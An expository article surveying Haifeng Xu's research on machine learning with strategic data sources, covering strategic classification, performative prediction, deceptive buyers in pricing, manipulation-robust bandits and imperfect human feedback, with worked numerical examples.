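# Haifeng Xu's research on learning from strategic agents and strategic data

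## Xu's research programme and the ideas behind it

Haifeng Xu is a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who studies machine learning in settings where the people or firms supplying the data have a stake in what the algorithm learns. For example, a bank's model learns from forms that loan applicants fill in themselves, a video platform learns from clicks that creators compete for, and a chatbot learns partly from the judgments of paid raters. Any of these people may benefit from distorting the data, and much of Xu's work asks what a learning algorithm can still achieve when they do. His results are mostly theorems about simplified models, and they draw on learning theory and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

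UChicago's computer science department lists Xu as an associate professor and director of the SIGMA lab (Strategic IntelliGence for Machine Agents). He previously worked at the University of Virginia, Harvard and the University of Southern California. The UChicago Data Science Institute connects his interest in the economics of data to his research on information design, the study of what to reveal to whom. In 2023 he received an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship, which supports a two-year project by a researcher without tenure. His project concerns how generative AI changes the creation of online content, according to his profile page at Schmidt Sciences, the funder.

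### When data react to the learner

Learning theory usually assumes that training data and future data come independently from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, a model that fits enough past examples will do nearly as well on new ones. The assumption does not account for people who learn the model's rules and change their data in response.

Suppose a bank finds in its old records that applicants with at least $10,000 in savings nearly always repay, and it announces that figure as its cut-off. Approval is worth $200 to an applicant, and padding an account with a relative's money for a week costs $100 per $1,000. Anyone whose real savings are between $8,000 and $10,000 now gains by padding the account up to the cut-off. The rule was accurate on the old records, but the bank's use of it changed how people apply, so it is no longer accurate on new applications.

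The applicant is a strategic agent, meaning a person, firm or program that chooses what a learner sees to get a better outcome for itself. Padding the account is a manipulation. The amount of padding is the applicant's best response, meaning the action that gives an agent the most given what the other side has announced or done. In the notation of *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026), an applicant with true features x presents the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is what the applicant gets from the classifier f and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x to x′.

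Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced "performative prediction" as a general framework for this kind of feedback, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed. A map D assigns to every model θ the distribution of data that appears once θ is in use. The learner wants a low average loss on D(θ), so θ affects the loss through both its predictions and the data used to test them. Retraining on fresh data does not guarantee the lowest such loss. A bank that keeps refitting its decision rule to the latest applications may settle on one that is best for the data it produces, even though another rule would have a lower loss once applicants had reacted to it.

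Methods for ordinary distribution shift do not carry over directly either. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) explains that their guarantees usually depend on how far the test data are from the training data, which can be assessed using a sample from the test distribution or prior knowledge of it. Here the test distribution does not exist until the learner has picked a model.

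### Games, bandits and hired help

The bank and its applicants are playing a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and a follower then responds to it. A city that posts its parking fines and a driver who decides whether to risk one are playing the same kind of game. Moving first can help the leader, because a credible commitment shapes the follower's response. But to choose a good rule, the leader has to know what the follower wants, and a follower who understands this has a reason to misrepresent its preferences.

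Often the learner does not know how good its own options are. In a bandit problem, it chooses repeatedly among options whose average rewards it can discover only by trying them, like an office worker picking a lunch place in a new town. Regret is how much less the learner earns over T rounds than the best benchmark policy would have. If the best restaurant averages 8 points out of 10, and the worker eats 30 of 100 lunches at one that averages 6 and the rest at the best, the regret is 60 points.

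Theorists look for sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. Regret of √T comes to 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 a round, and to 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 a round. With linear regret, the average stays the same however long the learner continues. When agents are strategic, the benchmark must account for the fact that they would have behaved differently under a policy the learner did not use. A regret bound in this field therefore means little without the assumption about how they would have responded.

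The principal-agent problem arises when you pay someone to act for you, but their interests differ from yours and you cannot fully see what they do or know. A homeowner who hires a builder can see the finished wall but not the insulation behind it. A company that buys labels for training data has much the same problem, as do chatbot developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. For example, a rater reads two answers to a request for a pancake recipe and marks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such choices, then adjusts the chatbot to score well on it. A rater paid per comparison earns as much for always picking the longer answer as for checking the quantities, and can probably finish each comparison faster.

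### The two halves of the 2023 survey

Xu's short 2023 survey, *The Economics of Machine Learning*, sets out the SIGMA lab's agenda under two headings. It describes the lab's own projects and is not a neutral review of the field. "Machine learning for economics" covers algorithms for economic problems, from basic game theory to recommender systems and national security. "Economics for machine learning" applies economic reasoning to machine learning itself: how to price data and models, how to repair peer review at overloaded conferences, and how to learn when people game the learner.

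One result from the first half shows that a group can play badly for a very long time even when each player has low regret. An action is dominated if some alternative beats it whatever the other players do, and once everybody drops their dominated actions, further actions may become dominated. Wu, Xu and Yao proved that a large family of standard no-regret algorithms can take exponentially many rounds to eliminate all such actions. Their own algorithm, which gradually discounts old rewards, needs only polynomially many rounds when every player runs it.

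Earlier attempts to infer a follower's preferences from observed play assumed a perfectly rational follower and ran into hardness results. Xu and colleagues instead assumed that the follower sometimes errs, but makes serious errors less often than minor ones, and this made inference easier. The intuition is that a flawless player's choices show only which action ranks first, whereas the frequency of small errors also indicates how much better that action is than the alternatives.

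The second half opens with "incentive-aware machine learning". Xu gives loan approval and content recommendation as settings where people game a learner, and he includes two lines of work under this topic: strategic classification, in which people alter their features at a cost after seeing the classifier, and bandit problems in which the options themselves inflate their rewards. He says earlier work on manipulated test data mostly took one of two extreme views, that the people behind the data are all adversaries or that they all want the same favourable label. Most real applicants fit neither description. They have their own interests, which sometimes coincide with the learner's, and a learner that assumes pure malice gives up accuracy it could have kept.

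The division between the two halves is a little arbitrary. Work on attackers who fake their preferences to mislead a defender is in the first half, under security, although the defender has the same problem as the bank.

### Withstanding, verifying, changing incentives

A learner can respond to manipulation in three ways, and each has a drawback. The bank could withstand it by raising the cut-off to $12,000. Padding an account by more than $2,000 isn't worthwhile, so only people who really have at least $10,000 will reach the new cut-off, which restores the original separation. But honest applicants with $11,000 must now pad their accounts to get a loan they deserve.

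The bank could verify the data, say by asking for six months of statements, but this takes staff time and works only if the data can be checked. Or it could change the incentives by replacing the cut-off with a sliding scale, on which each extra $1,000 of declared savings brings the applicant only $50 worth of better terms. Padding costs the applicant $100 per $1,000, so everybody reports the truth. The drawback is that the bank now offers partial terms to people it would have turned away.

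These options overlap in practice. An applicant who expects a check of six months of statements will not bother to borrow money from a relative for a week, so verification also works through incentives. The distinction still matters for Xu's theorems, because they offer different kinds of guarantee. The work on manipulated bandits concerns withstanding manipulation, and it bounds the damage that a given manipulation budget can do. Chen, Li and Xu's work on selling data to a machine learner concerns verification in a market where neither side initially knows the quality of the data, so the seller must weigh the precision of a quality estimate against its cost.

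The survey's main example of changing incentives comes from recommender systems. Yao, Xu and colleagues first studied a platform that shows each user the K most relevant items while creators compete for attention. They proved that the fraction of user welfare lost to this competition is bounded, and that the bound depends on K and on how random users' choices are. They then showed that a broad class of common payment rules, which they call merit-based and monotone, inevitably loses a constant fraction of welfare. Their alternative way of paying creators makes the competition a potential game, meaning that a single quantity rises whenever any creator makes a change that benefits that creator. If the platform sets payments so that this quantity is user welfare, creators' self-interested changes increase welfare. This depends on the platform being able to measure welfare, or a proxy for it,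 and on creators responding to pay roughly as the model assumes.

### What Xu has said in public

Xu's public statements are mostly about online platforms and their creators and users. In the 2025 interview published as Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he said that many platforms are "designed to be functional, but not optimized", and that they favour popular subjects such as pop music and sport while underserving the many users who want classical music or history. He also argued that a designer who ignores how creators and users will react may improve a system's accuracy but leave people worse off.

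Xu was both worried and hopeful about generative AI. He feared that creators who must compete with a much faster tool may leave, that a few giant companies could end up producing most online content, and that AI developers would then run short of the human work they need to train their models. His group's first model of this competition had an encouraging result, with AI supplementing human creation and never displacing it. But the model made the strong assumption that all content has a single style, is equally hard to make and loses popularity at the same rate. Later work distinguishes topics that go stale in days, such as news, from those that don't, such as basic mathematics. Xu also offers forecasts and advice that are not backed by theorems. He expects authentic human data to become more valuable and data brokers to negotiate with AI companies for many creators at once, and he suggested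 that creators could band together for bargaining power.

Some of this work has been tested in a live product. The 2023 survey mentions three weeks of "very promising" tests of new creator rewards on a large social media platform. UChicago CS's *Rethinking Online Content Ecosystems through the Lens of Computational Economics* (2025), the abstract of a March 2025 talk, mentions tests with about 10 million users on Instagram Reels. Neither gives the size of the effect. By December 2025 Xu was speaking about economics and language models. His abstract for Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Interplay of Economic Thinking and Language Models* (2025) describes the use of such models in economic domains as largely underexplored.

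### Strategic alignment

Jibang Wu, who wrote his doctorate under Xu and now teaches at NYU Shanghai, grouped the lab's concerns under the name "strategic alignment". In *Towards a Theory of Strategic Alignment*, Wu (2025) borrows the term from business management and uses it to mean coordinating the interests of all stakeholders so that the outcome benefits everyone. He compares it with value alignment, the more familiar project of making a model's behaviour fit human values or intentions.

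Strategic alignment is broader than aligning one model with one user's intent. A chatbot might do exactly what each user asks, yet its raters could still put too little effort into their work, or the journalists whose articles it summarises could lose their readers and stop writing. Value alignment takes human judgment as the target, while strategic alignment treats the person giving that judgment as another party with something to gain. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that existing alignment methods focus on technical questions and often neglect the social setting.

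Wu divides the subject in two. Feedback alignment is about learning from strategic data sources, such as applicants who conceal information or reviewers who submit misleading reports. Decision alignment is about choosing well when people respond to the decision. In his ride-hailing example, a third of riders always tip, and the rest tip on 10% of trips. Drivers accept a long trip only if the chance of a tip is at least 50%. If the app reveals nothing, the chance is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 10% = 40%, and drivers decline every long trip. If the app reveals each rider's type, drivers accept only the riders who always tip. Wu's scheme shows drivers the message "≥ 50% chance of tips" for all of those riders and for a random half of the others. Half of the riders with the message then always tip, so the chance of a tip is 55% and the message is true. Drivers accept these trips, and two-thirds of riders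 get a ride.

It is less clear that this benefits everyone. Suppose a driver's gain from a trip is proportional to how far the chance of a tip exceeds the 50% break-even point. Per request, drivers then gain nothing from silence, 2/3 × 5 = 3.3 points from Wu's message, and 1/3 × 50 = 16.7 points from full disclosure. The platform picks the scheme, and the mathematics guarantees only that drivers will follow the recommendation. This is a weaker condition than mutual benefit, and the word "alignment" can obscure the difference.

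Wu told UChicago CS that internet companies "are not interested in applying our algorithms", because they would have to rebuild much of their existing architecture and because weak competition and regulation give them little reason to improve. The Instagram tests suggest that this is not true of every company or algorithm. Wu hopes regulators will take the theory as evidence that a platform can serve society and still protect its revenue.

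## Learning from people who alter or fake their data

Everyone who applied to the bank with the savings cut-off wanted a loan, so the bank could correct for padded savings by raising the cut-off. In other cases, people disagree about which outcome they want. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could work from home or had paid leave tended to want a test, while some lower-paid workers without leave preferred to avoid one because they feared losing income. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021), which Xu co-authored, uses this case to motivate a model in which people may want different outcomes, and to different degrees.

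### A model with mixed preferences

The model describes each person by features x, a true label y (+1 or −1) and a number r, which is what the label +1 is worth to that person. r is negative for someone who wants to avoid that label. Changing the features from x to z costs c(z; x). After the learner announces a classifier h, each person presents the z that maximises r·1[h(z) = +1] − c(z; x), where 1[h(z) = +1] is 1 if h labels z positive and 0 otherwise. The learner sees z and tries to predict y.

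Older models are special cases. If r is 0 for everyone, this is ordinary classification. If r is 1 for everyone, it is the strategic classification model that Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016. If everyone wants the opposite of their true label, it is the adversarial model that security researchers use. All of these models make learning much easier by assuming that the learner trains on unaltered features and knows people's preferences and costs, and that people manipulate their features only after training.

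Suppose a health agency uses a questionnaire to score people's exposure to a virus, and everyone with an honest score of 600 or more should be tested. Each person gains 2 from getting the decision they want and loses 0.05 for each point they move their score by answering falsely, so moving it by up to 40 points is worthwhile. If everyone wants a test, a cut-off of 640 sorts them correctly, because people with an honest score of 600 can just reach it and people at 599 can't. If everyone wants to avoid a test, the cut-off must be 560, because someone at 600 would have to lower their score by more than 40 points to escape testing.

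With both groups present, no single cut-off classifies everyone correctly. At 600, the agency tests people who want a test and have true scores between 560 and 599, and it misses people who don't want one and have true scores between 600 and 639. Raising the cut-off to 640 classifies the willing correctly, but lets the unwilling avoid a test with true scores of up to 679. If both groups have the same number of people at every score, any cut-off between 560 and 640 misclassifies people at a total of 80 score points across the two groups, and a cut-off outside that range does worse.

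### How much data the learner needs

VC-dimension is the usual measure of how much data a family of classifiers needs. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. Its VC-dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Rules of the form "test everyone above this score" can shatter one person but not two, because no such rule tests the lower scorer and skips the higher one. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but not four, and in general linear classifiers with d features have VC-dimension d + 1. A family that can produce more labellings can also fit more chance patterns in the data, so it needs more examples.

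Sundaram and colleagues define the strategic VC-dimension by attaching a preference r to each point, letting every point respond to the classifier, and counting the patterns of labels that result. If this dimension is d, a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is within ε of the best in the family. The proof treats r as one more feature, which turns the strategic problem into an ordinary one.

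Strategic behaviour can make the VC-dimension much larger. The paper constructs a family of classifiers whose ordinary VC-dimension is 1 but whose strategic VC-dimension is arbitrarily large. For linear classifiers on d features, however, the strategic VC-dimension is still at most d + 1, whatever people's preferences, provided that a given change is equally hard for everyone. It is smaller if people can change some features without effort, because any rule that relies on such a feature lets everyone choose their own label, so the learner can ignore that rule.

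The testing example shows why linear rules need no extra data. A person with score x is tested exactly when x + r/0.05 reaches the cut-off. People who want a test therefore get the same result as honest people with 40 more points, and people who don't want one get the same result as those with 40 fewer. The agency is still applying a cut-off, but to shifted scores, and shifting the scores does not let cut-offs produce any new patterns.

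However, the shift can put people in the wrong order. Suppose someone who wants a test has a true score of 570, and someone who doesn't want one has a true score of 620. After the shift, their scores appear as 610 and 580, so the agency can't set a cut-off that tests the second person without also testing the first. The theorem guarantees only that the agency will get close to the best available cut-off, and here even that results in many mistakes, however many questionnaires the agency collects.

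The condition on costs also matters, though the paper's abstract omits it when it describes the strategic dimension of linear classifiers as "always upper bounded by its standard VC-dimension". If each person has their own costs, the dimension can be infinite, even with two features and everyone wanting the same label. In the proof, many people have identical features but different costs for changing them in each direction. These costs are chosen so that for any group of people, there is a line that exactly this group finds worth crossing. The learner can then produce every pattern of labels, so no amount of data gives the usual guarantee.

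Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming "separable" costs, under which the strategic dimension is at most 2 for any family of classifiers, provided nobody is indifferent to how they are classified. But separable costs imply that, for any two sets of features, changing one into the other has zero cost in at least one direction. If one student has 80 in maths and 95 in literature, and another has the reverse, at least one of them could change their scores to match the other's at no cost. Sundaram and colleagues reasonably call this unrealistic.

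### When the best rule is hard to find

Even with enough data, a computer may not be able to find the best rule in reasonable time. The analysis covers cases where some linear rule sorts everyone correctly after they manipulate, since without such a rule the problem is hard even when everyone is honest. Whether a computer can find the rule then depends on who wants the positive label most. Preferences are "adversarial" if nobody wants their own true label. They are "essentially adversarial" if everyone who should get −1 wants +1 at least as much as anyone who should get +1 does. The bank's applicants, who all value a loan equally, meet the second, weaker condition.

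| Cost of changing features | Preferences | Data needed | Finding the best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Essentially adversarial | No more than usual | Fast |
| Same for everyone | Any | No more than usual | NP-hard |
| Differs between people | Adversarial | Can be unlimited | Fast |
| Differs between people | Essentially adversarial | Can be unlimited | NP-hard |

"Fast" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. To prove hardness, the authors show that a fast method would also solve the partition problem (can you split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums?), for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is a worst-case result about many features. With a single score, the health agency can try every cut-off. The proof also covers only one approach, minimising mistakes on the training sample, and the authors leave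 open whether another learning method would be fast.

Hostile people make the computation easier because the learner only has to guard against one kind of pressure. When preferences are mixed, it must let some people change their data and stop others from doing so.

### When a random cut-off helps

Drawing the classifier at random can beat the best fixed one when people are strategic, but never when everyone is honest. Suppose the health agency announces that, after people have answered, it will draw its cut-off uniformly at random from 579 to 621. Each point of shading then changes a person's chance of a test by at most 1/42. They would gain at most about 0.048 from that change and lose 0.05 by shading, so nobody shades. The agency still makes mistakes when it draws a cut-off some way from 600, but they average about 21 points' worth of people instead of 80. The drawback is that two people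 who give identical answers on different days may get different decisions.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, showed that for simple cost functions and a single feature, the most efficient random classifier leads everyone to reveal their true features. The journal version of Xu's paper, *PAC-learning for Strategic Classification* (2023), extends the benefit of randomness to several features and mixed preferences. In some of its examples, randomness eliminates errors that no fixed classifier can avoid. In one, four people stand on a line at −1, −0.8, 0.8 and 1, and the two on the right should be positive. The inner two don't care about the outcome, but the outer two would each move up to 1.2 to get the wrong label. Any fixed cut-off that separates the inner pair is close enough for at least one outer person to cross. A coin toss between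 cut-offs at −0.3 and 0.3 sorts all four correctly, because neither outer person gains by moving. Crossing the nearer cut-off takes a move of 0.7 and gives a half chance of the wrong label, which is worth a move of only 0.6. Crossing both takes a move of 1.3, which is more than the 1.2 they are willing to move.

Choosing among classifiers at random can deter manipulation because manipulation takes effort or money, and a smaller chance of success can make it not worthwhile. Research on adversarial attacks usually lets the attacker make any change within some limit without penalty, such as changing each pixel of an image slightly. Sundaram and colleagues prove that in this setting, if a random mix of classifiers makes no mistakes, then each classifier in the mix makes none either, so the randomness is unnecessary. Randomness can still help when perfect accuracy is impossible. In a five-point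 example, it reduces the minimum error from 1/5 to 1/10.

Nobody yet has a general method for computing the best random linear classifier. It isn't even clear how a person could efficiently work out the best response to one. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) describe randomised algorithms as "largely underexplored" in the online version of the problem, where the learner updates as people arrive one at a time.

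### Gaming or improvement?

All of these results assume that people's changes don't affect their true labels. That is plausible when people misreport answers on a questionnaire, but a borrower who pays off a credit card to raise their credit score may have become a safer borrower. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose true score is at least 600, and an applicant at 590 pays off enough debt to raise their true score to 640. Approving the loan would count as a mistake in the model, because the applicant's label is still the one they had before the change.

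Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod's *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) drops this assumption and lets people's outcomes depend on features they can change. By trying different rules and observing the outcomes, the decision-maker can choose a rule based on the improvement it causes as well as its accuracy. Chara Podimata's 2025 survey of incentive-aware machine learning also treats improvement as a separate topic from robustness to gaming. Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and study only gaming.

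So a lender can use their model to work out how to sort people, and how much data it needs, once it knows that changing a feature has no effect on repayment. The model doesn't identify which features are like that or which rule would encourage people to improve. It also leaves out what people spend on manipulation. With a cut-off of 640, for example, someone whose real score is 600 gets the right decision but spends 2 to obtain something worth 2.

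### Pretending to want something else

In many settings, unlike in the classification model, the learner is still trying to find out what people want, so people can benefit from faking their preferences. The idea comes from security games, which Nguyen and Xu studied in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (2019). A defender who assigns patrols can use past attacks to infer which targets attackers value. An attacker who cares most about the port might attack the airport a few times so that the patrols move there.

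Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study the same trick in Stackelberg games generally. The follower consistently behaves like a follower of a different type, and a leader with no other information can't tell the two apart. Xu and his colleagues expect this to be the most common form of deception in practice, because it is the simplest.

*The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark* (Dawkins, Han and Xu, 2021) works out how much such a trick can cost a seller. The seller knows nothing about a buyer except how the buyer responds to prices. The buyer's true value for a quantity x is v(x), but the buyer always behaves as if it were some other function u(x). The seller learns u and sets the price per unit that would be most profitable if u were the buyer's true value. The buyer then buys whatever a person with value u would buy.

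The buyer's best lie is to pick a target bundle of goods and pretend to want exactly that bundle, with half of it worth half as much and anything beyond it worth nothing. The buyer sets the pretended value of the whole bundle as low as possible while still letting the seller earn at least as much from selling the whole bundle as from selling any fraction of it.

The profit this leaves the seller depends on the seller's costs. (The paper calls this profit "revenue," although it subtracts production costs.) In one of its examples, the true value of x units is 64√x and producing them costs x², so each unit costs more to make than the one before. An honest buyer would face a price of 16 per unit and buy 4 units, leaving the seller a profit of 48 and the buyer a gain of 64. A deceptive buyer also buys 4 units, but at a price of 8 each, which reduces the seller's profit to 16 and raises the buyer's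 gain to 96.

Rising marginal costs protect the seller here. The 4 units cost 16 to produce, an average of 4 each, but the last bit of production costs 8 per unit. At a price of 4 the seller would rather sell fewer, so the buyer has to pretend to value the units at 8 each, and the seller profits on all the cheaper production before that. For any convex cost function c, the seller's profit is x*·c′(x*) − c(x*), where x* is the quantity traded. This is the Bregman divergence of the cost function between zero and x*, a measure of how sharply the cost curve bends.

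With concave costs, where each unit costs less to make than the last, the protection disappears. In the paper's example, the buyer's true value is 4x^(1/4) and the seller's cost is √x. The deceptive buyer gets 16 units for 4, exactly what they cost to make, so the seller earns no profit. (In practice the buyer would leave a tiny margin so that the seller prefers to trade.) An honest buyer would have faced a price so high that they bought only 1/16 of a unit, with a profit of 0.25 for the seller and a gain of 1.5 for the buyer. The lie therefore wipes out the seller's profit but raises the total gain from trade from 1.75 to 4, so a regulator might not object to it.

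Dawkins and colleagues show that more flexible prices, such as bulk discounts, don't necessarily help a seller when the buyer lies. They prove that allowing every concave pricing scheme leads to exactly the same result as a flat price per unit, and they give an example where a class of schemes between these two leaves the seller strictly worse off. With an honest buyer, extra options can't hurt the seller, who can ignore them. But a lying buyer chooses the lie with the seller's options in mind, so new options can make new lies profitable. Dawkins and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a more flexible model fits its training data better and new data worse.

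They also show that with many goods, finding the best lie is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to come reasonably close. This gives the seller some protection because buyers can't always compute such a lie in practice, although a buyer with a decent lie may still do well.

The assumption that the buyer sticks to the lie is a strong one. In the first example, the buyer wants 16 units at a price of 8 but has to stop at 4. The paper also assumes that the buyer knows the seller's costs and that the seller has no prior idea of what buyers want. A seller who had dealt with similar customers might be suspicious of one who wants exactly 4 units. The paper leaves open how much such knowledge would help the seller.

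### Why honest mistakes help

Although deception makes people's preferences harder to learn, their ordinary mistakes can make them easier to learn. The survey's result about followers who sometimes make mistakes comes from *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022). A leader commits to different strategies and observes the follower's responses. Under the "quantal response" model, the follower picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × payoff), so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. In experiments with people, λ has been between about 4 and 16 when payoffs range from 0 to 1.

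Suppose λ is 8 and the follower chooses action A 80% of the time and action B 20%. The odds are 4 to 1, so A's payoff is higher by ln(4)/8, or about 0.17. A perfectly rational follower would always choose A, so the leader could measure the payoff gap only by adjusting its own strategy until the follower switched to B. In the worst case, earlier methods based on this kind of evidence need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game.

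With quantal responses, a leader who has m actions needs to see the follower's choice probabilities for only m different strategies, however many actions the follower has. In practice, the leader sees only individual choices and has to estimate the probabilities from them. The number of observations needed grows roughly in proportion to m/(ρε²), where ε is the error allowed and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action. The algorithm plays each action many times, counts the responses and converts the frequencies into payoff differences.

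The mistakes also reveal the payoffs of actions that a rational follower would never take, and these can matter a great deal. In the paper's opening example, the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A leader who expects perfect rationality ignores the second action and picks an option that yields 1.1 over one that yields 0.9. But a follower with λ = 8 takes the second action about 31% of the time. When that happens, the leader loses 99 with the first option and gains 100 with the other.

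The advantage fades as the follower becomes more rational. With a payoff gap of 0.17 and a λ of 100, the follower would choose the worse action about once in 30 million rounds. Wu and colleagues partly solve this by mixing the leader's actions so that the follower's options are closer in value, but their method still gets worse as λ rises. Learning from very erratic followers is also slow, because their choices depend little on their payoffs. The experiments used only computer-generated games because the real security data are confidential. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) applies the same model of mistakes to games in which both sides choose from a continuous range of actions.

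Noise helps because it depends on the follower's true payoffs in a known way, so enough observations will reveal them. The deceptive buyer's choices depend on u instead of v, so more observations only make the seller more certain of u. A buyer could even add fake mistakes that fit u, and the algorithm would then recover the wrong preferences very precisely.

The same distinction applies to human feedback, at least by analogy. Developers who train a reward model on raters' comparisons usually assume a two-option version of this rule, in which raters choose an answer more often the better it is. Under that assumption, a rater's occasional slips help show how much better one answer is than another. But if a rater always picks the longer answer to save time, the errors aren't random, and collecting more of the same comparisons won't correct the reward model.

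## Learning from distorted rewards and human feedback

A learner that tries the same options repeatedly has some natural protection from manipulation, because later genuine rewards dilute a fake one. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, determine how far this protection goes. In their version of the bandit problem, each option, such as a restaurant on a recommendation app, has an owner who wants the learner to choose it as often as possible. The owner can inflate the option's rewards, for example by giving diners free desserts to get better ratings, but has a fixed budget for this over all T rounds.

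### Why a fixed budget runs out

Suppose the best restaurant averages 8 points, a rival averages 6, and the rival can add 100 points in total. After n visits, the rival's average has risen by 100/n, so it looks better than the best restaurant only for its first 50 visits. The app loses 2 points on each of those visits, or about 100 in total, which equals the rival's budget. A rival averaging 7.5 could fool the app for 200 visits, but the app would lose only half a point on each, so the total loss would again be 100.

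This leaves out luck, which real algorithms have to allow for. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each option's average, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less, and picks the highest total. Epsilon-greedy picks the highest average most of the time and a random option otherwise, with random picks becoming rarer. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option at random, from a range that narrows with experience, and picks the highest draw. All three rely on averages, which dilute fake rewards. Feng and co-authors prove that the algorithms' regret is of order max{B, K ln T}, where B is the total budget of the inferior options and K is the number of options. The K ln T term is the usual regret from exploring.

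For UCB, an option with budget Bᵢ whose true average is Δᵢ below the best adds at most max{3Bᵢ, 81σ² ln T/Δᵢ} + 1 + 3Δᵢ to the regret, where σ measures the noise in rewards and T is the number of rounds. For the rival averaging 6, with σ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the exploration term is 373. A budget of 100 makes the manipulation term only 300, so it doesn't raise the bound. A budget of 1,000 raises the bound to about 3,000, which is 0.3 a round over 10,000 rounds but only about 0.003 a round over a million.

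The guarantee no longer holds if the budget grows in proportion to T. If the rival can spend one point per round, its 10,000 points over 10,000 rounds are enough to look better for 5,000 visits and make the app lose 10,000 points. Over a million rounds, the app can lose a million points. The average loss stays at 1 point per round, so regret is linear. The guarantee doesn't cover a restaurant chain that can afford free desserts indefinitely.

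No better bound is possible for UCB, even if owners act purely in their own interest. Whatever the other owners do, an owner's best strategy is to spend the whole budget the first time the app picks the restaurant, which causes regret proportional to B. In simulations with three options averaging 5, 8 and 10, regret rose roughly linearly with the total budget under all three algorithms, and Thompson sampling had the lowest regret.

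The result also requires that nobody can lower the best option's rewards. Earlier research on adversarial attacks found that an attacker who can do this can cause linear regret under UCB or epsilon-greedy with a budget of only order ln T. A few fake bad reviews could make the app almost stop recommending the best restaurant, and then few honest reviews would arrive to correct the mistake.

### When sellers describe their own products

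On many platforms, sellers can misdescribe their products for free, so no budget limits them. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024), which Xu co-authored, studies this case. In each round a user arrives, and every seller reports features x that indicate how well its product suits that user. The platform picks one product and observes the user's satisfaction. This equals θ*·x* plus noise, where x* is the product's true features and θ* gives the weight of each feature.

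A platform that believes the reports and picks the most promising product suffers linear regret in every Nash equilibrium (where no seller would gain by changing its strategy alone), even if the platform knows θ*. All sellers make their products look as good as possible to every user, so the platform cannot use the reports to tell which is best. LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, fails in the same way, as does an algorithm designed to withstand limited corruption.

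To counter this, the platform compares what each seller promised with what its users got. If the promised total exceeds the actual total by more than noise could plausibly explain, the platform excludes the seller permanently. When the platform knows θ*, it allows a margin of 2√(n log T) after choosing a seller n times. With T = 10,000 rounds, the margin is about 61 after 100 selections and 303 after 2,500. The margin per selection falls from 0.61 to 0.12, so a seller that the platform keeps choosing can exaggerate less and less on average. The platform almost never excludes an honest seller, and lying can win a seller at most about √T extra selections.

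If the platform doesn't know θ*, false reports also distort its estimate of which features matter. Kleine Buening and his co-authors found that the platform doesn't need an accurate estimate. It fits a separate one for each seller, so that no seller can affect another's, and excludes a seller when even a low estimate of the reward implied by its reports exceeds a high estimate of the reward it delivered. With K sellers and d features, regret is of order d√(KT) if every seller is honest and at most of order dK²√(KT) in any equilibrium, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten sellers, the second bound is 100 times larger than the first, though the researchers suspect that a better analysis could remove the extra K² factor.

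They also simulated five sellers who adjusted their reports over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did better at the start, when the sellers were honest, but by the end it was almost as bad as choosing at random. The new algorithm performed about equally well throughout. Sellers still altered their features, but this had little effect on which products the algorithm chose.

The theorems assume that sellers never understate their value, and this assumption matters more than it may seem. Suppose a product is worth 0.9 to half of users and 0.1 to the rest, and its seller always reports 0.5. The promised and actual totals match, so the platform keeps choosing it over an honest rival worth 0.4 to everyone, and half of the users get a product worth 0.1 to them instead of 0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that, without strong assumptions about the noise, the platform can't tell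 such a seller from an honest one.

Exclusion also works only on sellers who expect to come back. *Truthful mechanisms for linear bandit games with private contexts* (2025) considers people who misreport their circumstances to get a better recommendation once. It uses a version of Thompson sampling that gives them no reason to lie and has regret of order ln T.

### Learning from imperfect comparisons

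People often find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to score each one. Another of Xu's papers, *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024), studies what a learner can achieve when these comparisons contain errors. For example, a music app might play a user two songs in each round, ask which was better, and try to find the combination of energy, tempo and other features that the user likes most. This is called a dueling bandit problem.

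If μ(a) is how much the user really likes song a, the user picks a over a′ with probability σ(μ(a) − μ(a′) + c), where σ converts a difference into a probability and c is the user's error in judging the difference. With the common logistic σ and no error, a user who likes one song 1 unit more than another picks it 73% of the time. An error of −1 reduces this to 50%.

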